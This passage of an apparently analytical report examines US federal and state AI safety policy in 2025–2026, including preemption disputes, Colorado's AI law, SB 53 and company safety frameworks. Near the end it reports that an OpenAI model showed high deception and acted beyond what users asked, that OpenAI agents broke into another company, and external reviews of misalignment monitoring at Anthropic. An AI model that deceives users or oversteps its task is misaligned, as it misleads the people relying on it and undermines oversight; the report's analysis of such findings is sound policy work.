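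The department let selected partners resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

For 18 days, this restriction was stricter than anything in the California or New York laws. It was binding and took effect immediately. But it applied to only one company, the government withdrew it, and no general rule followed, so it does not meet the criterion that a tightening should last.

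It may still have changed how developers saw the voluntary scheme, because a developer that has just seen a rival lose its best product overnight has good reason to agree to a voluntary test. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model later that month, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

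### A secret framework and a task force

The White House showed its framework for testing models to a group of companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the framework, but that the public does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Secrecy can keep attackers from learning what the tests look for, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether companies follow the framework.

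On 29 September Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). He and six companies also signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord, like the testing framework, is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

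Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The appointments suggest the White House took the risks more seriously, but announcing a task force does not give developers new duties.

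The president's statements about AI varied, and none of them changed the law. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

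### Does federal policy fit the claim?

| Federal action | Binding on AI developers? | Effect on their legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | Yes | Looser |
| Executive Order 14179 and the action plan, 2025 | No | No direct change |
| AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI, June 2025 | No | None |
| Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Mainly binds publishers and platforms | Little change |
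| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | None |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Yes, one company | Stricter for 18 days |
| Accord and task force, autumn 2026 | No | None |

Federal policy in 2025 fits the claim that competition loosens safety rules, although most of the loosening happened in a single day and partisanship explains much of it. Changes during the rest of the year were mainly in tone.

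In 2026, rivalry with other countries discouraged general duties on the companies that build AI models, but it also gave the government a reason to restrict who could use a powerful model. Trump cited China when he rejected the longer review. Fear of foreign rivals also helped justify the harshest measure, since one legal basis for Lutnick's letter was the risk that the models would end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

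## Has Washington managed to override state AI laws?

No, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws by early December 2026, and President Trump's order against them could not override them by itself. Supporters of a federal override tried and failed to pass one through a budget bill in 2025, then a defence bill, then separate bills in 2026. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to MultiState figures reported by S&P Global.

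Federal pressure did contribute to one retreat. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law on discrimination by AI systems with a narrower one, weeks after Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state and the US Justice Department joined the suit.

### What can displace a state law

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but an executive order cannot create new rules for states or companies unless the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* explains that state AI laws stay in effect until someone successfully challenges them in court or Congress overrides them. If Norvane, the fictional developer, stopped publishing its safety framework because of Trump's order, California could still seek a fine.

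A state law can lose its force in three ways:

- Congress passes a statute that bars states from regulating the subject, or that conflicts with the state law so directly that a company cannot obey both.
- A federal agency issues a conflicting rule. The rule is valid only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.
- A court finds that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law.

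### The commerce-clause argument

The Constitution's commerce clause gives Congress power over trade between the states. The Supreme Court has long held that the clause also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or place a burden on interstate trade that clearly outweighs the local benefits.

Critics of state AI laws argue that because a developer sells the same model across the country, a change required by New York also reaches people in Texas, who had no vote on the rule. In a March 2026 letter, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, named New York's RAISE Act as a target and argued that it made New York a "de facto national regulator", S&P Global reported.

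Many state laws affect products sold nationwide, and this alone does not make them invalid. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though almost all the pork eaten in California came from other states. The court rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it changes how companies operate in other states.

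SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be hard to challenge as discrimination against out-of-state developers, since a developer in Seattle has the same duties as one in San Francisco. The burden is also modest, because the main duties are to publish documents and report incidents, and the two states use much of the same wording. A challenge based on burden would be stronger if two states demanded opposite behaviour from the same model. The justices in the pork case disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits, which leaves some room for such a challenge.

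Free speech may be a more promising argument against the frontier laws, because these laws force developers to publish information. Courts often let states require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. But a safety framework also contains a company's opinions about future risks, and judges have been more sceptical of laws that compel opinions.

### The moratorium and the defence bill

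In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety duties to replace them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority, so Republicans could have passed the moratorium without any Democrats.

A budget bill may contain only measures that affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium on state AI laws as a condition for receiving certain federal money. Some Republicans also opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried that it would block laws that protect children and musicians. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, then withdrew her support and proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

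The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the deal had already collapsed and even Cruz voted to remove the provision. Still, the provision's supporters had failed to find 50 votes in a Senate where Republicans held 53 seats. Forty attorneys general and hundreds of state legislators from both parties had opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Some Democrats had supported it, including Colorado's governor, Jared Polis.

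Late in 2025, Republican leaders in the House tried to add an override to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year because the armed forces depend on it. Members of both parties objected again, and negotiators left the override out in early December. Days later, Trump issued an executive order instead.

### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, the White House argued that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that its companies had to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win. It also objected to a patchwork of 50 sets of state rules, to states regulating beyond their borders, and to laws that allegedly force ideological bias into models. The order is strong evidence that geopolitical rivalry motivates attempts to loosen safety rules, although the complaint about bias has nothing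 to do with China.

The order gave agencies these instructions:

| Instruction | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently overdue in late April |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Guidance still missing on 30 September |
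| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when its law overrides state rules on AI output | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission: consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state laws | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
| White House advisers: propose a law to Congress | None | Framework published on 20 March |

The Attorney General or a deputy chairs the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws (Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). It can argue that a law violates the commerce clause, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment.

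The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. That description could cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Other agencies had to consider whether they could refuse grants to states with conflicting AI laws, or award grants only if a state promised not to enforce those laws.

The order says the advisers' proposal to Congress should leave child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI to the states. These exceptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. The White House separately said it would not target state laws against fraud or laws that protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

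### Money and agency statements

Trump wanted to deny states with "onerous" AI laws the remaining money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. About $20 billion of the programme's $42 billion remained after the Commerce Department had approved most states' construction plans.

At a hearing on 30 June 2026, Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, told Congress that there was "no final decision" on linking the money to AI laws (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026)). She promised guidance during the summer. Doris Matsui, a Democrat from California, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". That is the plan's main legal weakness, because Congress decides what federal money is for. The order applies the condition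 only as far as federal law allows.

The threat is also poorly aimed, because the delay has hurt states with no important AI laws as much as California. At the end of September, six senators, including two Republicans, were still asking NTIA for the guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

The FTC's proposed policy statement relies on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under this theory, a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts an AI system's answers for ideological reasons. The federal ban would override a state law to the extent that the law requires such deception. The agency used Colorado's 2024 law as its example, although Colorado had replaced that law in May.

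The FTC's proposed statement would be guidance rather than a rule, as the law firm Steptoe notes, so a judge would not have to follow it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued in its comments that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the proposal violates free speech by letting the government judge which AI answers are accurate enough. Even if the FTC's theory is right, it would not clearly apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither requires a model to change its answers.

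### States kept legislating

State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. The Illinois legislature passed its frontier law almost unanimously. When reporters asked the sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, about Trump's threat, she said Illinois was "pretty independent."

Connecticut adopted a broad AI law in June that covers frontier models, hiring tools and companion chatbots, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). California passed SB 813, under which the state will certify independent organisations to check AI companies' safety claims. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger safety measures. Mills expected these to include outside evaluators and reports when a developer loses control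 of a model.

The Associated Press found that legislators had moved from sweeping laws, particularly those that hold developers responsible for bias, to narrower ones. Governors had vetoed or otherwise blocked several of the broader bills. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 more than a year before Trump's order, so the order cannot have started this trend, though it may have reinforced it.

### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

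Colorado passed SB 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It covered AI systems that help decide matters such as loans, jobs, insurance and school admissions. Developers of these systems and businesses using them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability.

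Polis signed the act but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation. In 2025, Attorney General Phil Weiser, Senator Michael Bennet, two members of Congress and the mayor of Denver, all fellow Democrats, pressed the legislature to delay the act, according to KUNC (2026), a Colorado public radio station. The legislature could not agree on a rewrite, so in August 2025 it delayed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

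In his December order, Trump criticised "a new Colorado law" on algorithmic discrimination and singled out no other state's AI law. On 17 March 2026, a group that Polis had formed published a draft bill to replace the law entirely, according to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*.

### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

xAI sued Weiser in federal court on 9 April. It made six constitutional claims, mainly about free speech and equal protection (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act", like writing a book, and that Colorado would force it to change its training data and instructions to match the state's views. The suit also quoted the doubts that Polis, Weiser and other Democrats had expressed.

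The free-speech argument fits a general-purpose chatbot like xAI's Grok better than a tool that scores loan applications. When a bank rejects an applicant, the state can regulate that decision without regulating anyone's opinions. But the act also placed duties on the developer, and xAI could argue that it had no practical way to separate decisions from opinions.

The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. It objected in particular to an exemption for AI used "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued that the exemption let companies deliberately treat people differently by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires. Harmeet Dhillon, the department's head of civil rights, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal (Axios'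 *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). She also complained that the states were coercing "our nation's technological innovators", but the legal case did not depend on competition with China.

Three days later the court paused enforcement with all sides' agreement. The National Law Review reported that Weiser had already promised not to enforce the act or write rules for it until the legislative session ended. The judge's *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) made that promise binding and extended it to any replacement passed in the same session.

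### A narrower replacement

Legislators had less than two weeks to pass the replacement, SB 26-189, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the change as a move from regulating "high-risk" systems to informing consumers and giving them rights.

Suppose a bank in Denver uses Norvane's software to screen loan applications. Under the 2024 act, both companies would have had to take reasonable care to keep the software from discriminating, and the bank would also have had to assess its effects. Under the new law, Norvane must give the bank technical documentation, and the bank must tell applicants that it uses the software and explain any rejection. Applicants can correct false personal data and ask for a meaningful review by a human (Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*). Ordinary discrimination laws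 still apply to the bank, but the new law imposes no separate duty to prevent discrimination.

SB 26-189 is weaker than the act it replaced, but it will still give rejected applicants rights that nobody in Colorado had before 2024, provided the state can enforce them.

Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the court's pause protects companies from punishment for violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has 28 days to make that request after the attorney general adopts final rules. If the rules became final on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January. If the judge then ruled on 1 April, Colorado could not punish violations that occurred on or before 15 April.

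Weiser published proposed rules on 11 August. At a hearing on 26 October, technology companies, banks and other businesses asked him to revise the rules and allow more time to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The rules were still not final, so the deadline for xAI's request had not begun to run. Jena Griswold, who won the election for attorney general in November, will take over the case (Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*).

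No court has decided whether Colorado's law violates the Constitution. EPIC thinks that some or all of xAI's claims may no longer matter, because the replacement law removed many of the disputed provisions. The law firm McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement too (*Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*).

This is the clearest case of a state cutting back an AI rule under federal pressure, but that pressure was only part of the cause. Polis had disliked the act from the start, the legislature had already delayed it, and his group published its draft three weeks before xAI sued. But earlier attempts to rewrite the act had failed, and this one succeeded within weeks of the Justice Department's intervention. Most likely, local opponents wanted a weaker law and federal pressure helped them get it. The act concerns discrimination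 rather than catastrophic risk, so its rewrite is weak evidence of whether California or New York would give up their frontier laws.

### Minnesota and the frontier laws

xAI had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI technology that undresses people in photographs. The law took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban restricted too much speech.

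The court refused to block the law, first on 31 July and again on 4 September (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Its main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed. It also found that xAI faced no irreparable harm and that the public interest strongly favoured Minnesota, but it did not assess the free-speech argument. xAI appealed the same day.

In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI in its fight against a "nudify" ban (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). The filing fits poorly with the White House's assurance that it would leave alone laws that protect consumers and children. It also came 15 months after Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which targets nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones.

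Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, and a court may reject a challenge as premature if the law has not yet affected anyone. SB 53, however, has applied since January 2026. Large developers may see little to gain from suing, since several of them supported or accepted these laws. The Justice Department could sue without them, but it would have to show why requiring developers to publish a safety plan is unconstitutional.

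### From an override to a federal minimum

In its legislative framework, published on 20 March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with its policy and to pass federal protections for children, intellectual property and free speech.

On 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The override would probably have suspended SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both regulate how companies develop models, but a law on how banks use AI might have survived.

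One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Associated Press reported "withering criticism" from leading members of both parties.

Obernolte and Trahan tried again on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, joined by Republican Scott Franklin of Florida. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a summary from the sponsors that lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The duties would depend on the developer's size. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules.

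The 2025 moratorium would have removed state duties and put nothing in their place. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, offered federal duties that included audits, which neither California nor New York requires. Obernolte defended the bill by saying that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", a goal Trump had cited against state regulation.

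The House had not voted on it by mid-September. Committees had passed eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The position in December 2026

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much else they demand:

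- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, and it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

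Under the MONITOR Act, Norvane would need the government's approval before releasing a new model, while SB 53 only requires it to publish a report by the day of release. California's and New York's stronger duties would remain in force alongside the federal ones, so New York could still demand an incident report within 72 hours.

None of the three proposals is law, and none is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, so control of Congress will change in January. This makes an override without federal safety duties less likely, although Trahan's work on the June draft shows that some Democrats would accept an override in return for federal rules.

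A stricter federal law would still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and his statements about AI regulation in November were mixed.

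## Did the rules change what developers do?

The rules made some safety promises by developers enforceable and led at least two companies to write new documents. But there is little evidence so far that the rules made developers more careful. Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required one. Some later weakened their voluntary promises, but EU rules still covered part of what they had dropped. When OpenAI shelved a new model in September 2026, it cited its own standards.

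### The case that the laws only copy existing practice

A law that requires companies to do what they already do burdens them very little, so a government can pass it without giving up any advantage over its rivals. Such a law would be weak evidence that governments can resist competitive pressure.

One of SB 53's own findings states that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The finding is reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset that matches legal rules with cases. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, concluded that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law.

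Much of that practice goes back to a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, Total Telecom reported, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate. Four more companies joined later.

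By December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, twelve companies had published a safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that all twelve described safeguards for released models, eleven described how they protected model weights, and nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to cover all three subjects, so a company like Google had already done much of the work needed to comply.

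### What the voluntary promises left out

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so at least eight of them were missing from METR's list, including IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai. Four leading developers had made an earlier promise, in November 2023, to let the British government test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

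A law can force companies to act when they ignore their promises, but only if it covers them. *OmniCompliance-100K* criticises Mistral AI for publishing few details about safety tests and training compute when it released models in 2023 and 2024. The dataset wrongly labels this a violation of a finding in SB 53. The models came out before the law, and a finding creates no duty. Mistral AI's models also probably fall below SB 53's compute threshold, though the EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover them.

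The frameworks that did exist contained weaker commitments than their length suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could feasibly have made much stronger commitments.

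These are scores for documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. The criteria are also stricter than SB 53 or the EU code, so a low score does not mean that a company broke either. But the study found that many of the promises were optional, which matters because SB 53 mostly enforces whatever a developer has written. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It would be hard to accuse a company of breaking that promise if it kept the system running.

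The laws also went beyond the frameworks in some respects. SB 53 sets binding rules on letting employees raise concerns safely, and only four of the twelve companies scored above 25% on this. Illinois will require annual independent audits, on which Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. Illinois passed that requirement after CSIS's analysis ended.

### Before and after the duties began

The clearest change since the laws took effect is that some companies now keep two sets of safety documents. The website TensorFeed reported that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

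This separation makes the legal promises clearer but may also narrow them, because a company can put its ambitious promises in the voluntary document and only what the law demands in the other. If it then breaks an ambitious promise, California may have no case under the duty to follow a published framework, though the state could still sue over a misleading statement.

Evidence on the EU code is also modest. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rated how openly 13 developers documented 39 models. Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, which had signed the code, made 18 of the models. Their models averaged 27.6 points, compared with 26.3 for the other 21:

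| Subject | Signatories of the full code | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The other developers probably did better on training and computing power because more of them publish their model weights, which usually means documenting how the model works. The comparison doesn't show what signing changed, because it doesn't follow the same companies over time. It also measures what the public can see, while much of the information the EU requires goes only to regulators and business customers.

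Incident reports cannot yet show a change either, because California keeps them confidential and its first annual summary is not due until 2027.

### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports are part of Anthropic's voluntary policy and are far more detailed than SB 53 requires.

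In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

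The next review concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also agreed that the risk was low as of July. They credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

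The October reviewers relied only on an internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but did neither.

METR had more access for two reviews it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automating AI research. The companion review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most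 informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

In this case, competition between companies directly reduced what the public could learn. SB 53 would not have prevented this, because it lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires.

No American law in force required these reviews. Google, Meta and OpenAI also joined Anthropic in a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). This supports the objection that leading developers are ahead of the law, at least in admitting outsiders. But developers can also stop admitting outsiders. That would matter because without the October review, the public would have had a more favorable picture of Anthropic's monitoring.

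### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). She also told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Neither explanation mentions a legal duty.

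OpenAI had already slowed down that summer. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back larger training runs for longer while it wrote stricter requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also found that Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, carried on, having insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

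The law may still have influenced these decisions. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, and California's legislature held a hearing on the attack eight days later. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches its "critical" threshold. Breaking that promise could be illegal if it is part of the framework OpenAI relies on under SB 53, but it is much harder to enforce if it appears only in the voluntary document.

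But OpenAI had good reasons to be cautious even without a law. Its agents had just broken into another company, and customers would not want a model that deceived them. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weak evidence that regulation works, and better evidence that commercial rivalry does not always push a company to release a model as soon as it can.

### When a company weakens its promises

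The best reply to the objection is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise just when competition makes it expensive to keep. Stelling and colleagues found three cases:

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts would test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted documents |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | It would update its safety arguments through testing and new threat models | It "may" update them if monitoring makes this necessary |
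| Anthropic, earlier versions to version 3 | It would pause training if its safeguards fell short | No promise to pause unilaterally |

xAI and Google DeepMind did not clearly justify their changes, while Anthropic explained its decision at length. The changes may also have affected the documents more than the companies' work, as Stelling and colleagues caution.

xAI weakened its promise in the same month that the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. It had just signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which calls for qualified outside evaluators, with some exceptions. So xAI still had a commitment to outside testing in Europe after dropping it from its own framework. It could withdraw from the code, but the AI Act would still require it to evaluate its most capable models and reduce their risks. The Commission could not enforce any of this until a year later.

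The difference between Europe and California is larger for Anthropic. California's SB 53 never required developers to pause, so after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the law required only that it publish a framework and follow it. The EU code, which Anthropic has signed, still commits it not to go ahead with a model if it judges the risks unacceptable.

Google DeepMind also allowed itself to consider how much risk its model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. This could lower standards across the whole industry. If one company releases a model that helps with cyberattacks, a second can argue that its own model adds little danger because the help is already available, and a third can then say the same. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act prohibits this reasoning, although developers have to describe how they assess risk.

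SB 53 makes it harder for developers to withdraw a promise quietly. Before 2026, if a rival announced a launch, Norvane, the fictional developer, could have deleted its promise to test for biological weapons without comment. Now it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. But it might still be able to change its framework, release the model untested and explain itself afterwards.

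## Why did these rules pass despite the rivalry?

Most of the rules passed because they placed modest duties on a few rich companies, several of which accepted those duties. California and the EU could also regulate without losing developers because their markets are large, and voters wanted more regulation, but neither market size nor public opinion explains when governments acted. The accidents of 2026 came too late to explain the first laws.

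Rivalry between countries still weakened some rules. The evidence that it did so is strong for a federal testing scheme in the United States, moderate for the EU and Korea, and weak for California and New York.

### Markets too big to leave

The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which trade makes rules stricter. A company that wants to sell in California must meet its consumer and environmental standards, and it is often cheaper to make one product for everyone than a separate one for California. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, extended the idea to the EU and called it the "Brussels effect". It depends on five conditions:

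- The jurisdiction has a large consumer market.
- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- The rules target something that cannot easily move. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave.
- Companies find it impractical or too expensive to follow different rules in different markets.

Companies may follow EU rules worldwide, even if no country outside the EU adopts them. They may also lobby their own governments to copy the rules, so that competitors at home have the same costs.

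Several of these conditions hold for AI. If Norvane, the fictional developer, moved from San Francisco to Texas, it would still have to publish a report whenever it released a new frontier model in California, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. A published safety framework can't be confined to one market either, because anyone can read it. Products are easier to separate. Some American technology firms have responded to EU rules by making versions only for Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*

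Market size does not explain the timing. California's market was just as attractive when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and so was the EU's when it postponed its high-risk rules in 2026. New York also moved in the opposite direction from the usual California effect. Its legislature passed a stricter bill before California acted, then cut it back to match California's law.

California's other advantage is that it hosts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, by the United States Studies Centre's count. But that also means it has more to lose if they leave. The California Chamber of Commerce warned that barring minors from chatbots could "easily push the AI industry out of California", according to *AI Regulation Battle Looms in California Despite Trump Threats* (Claims Journal, 2026).

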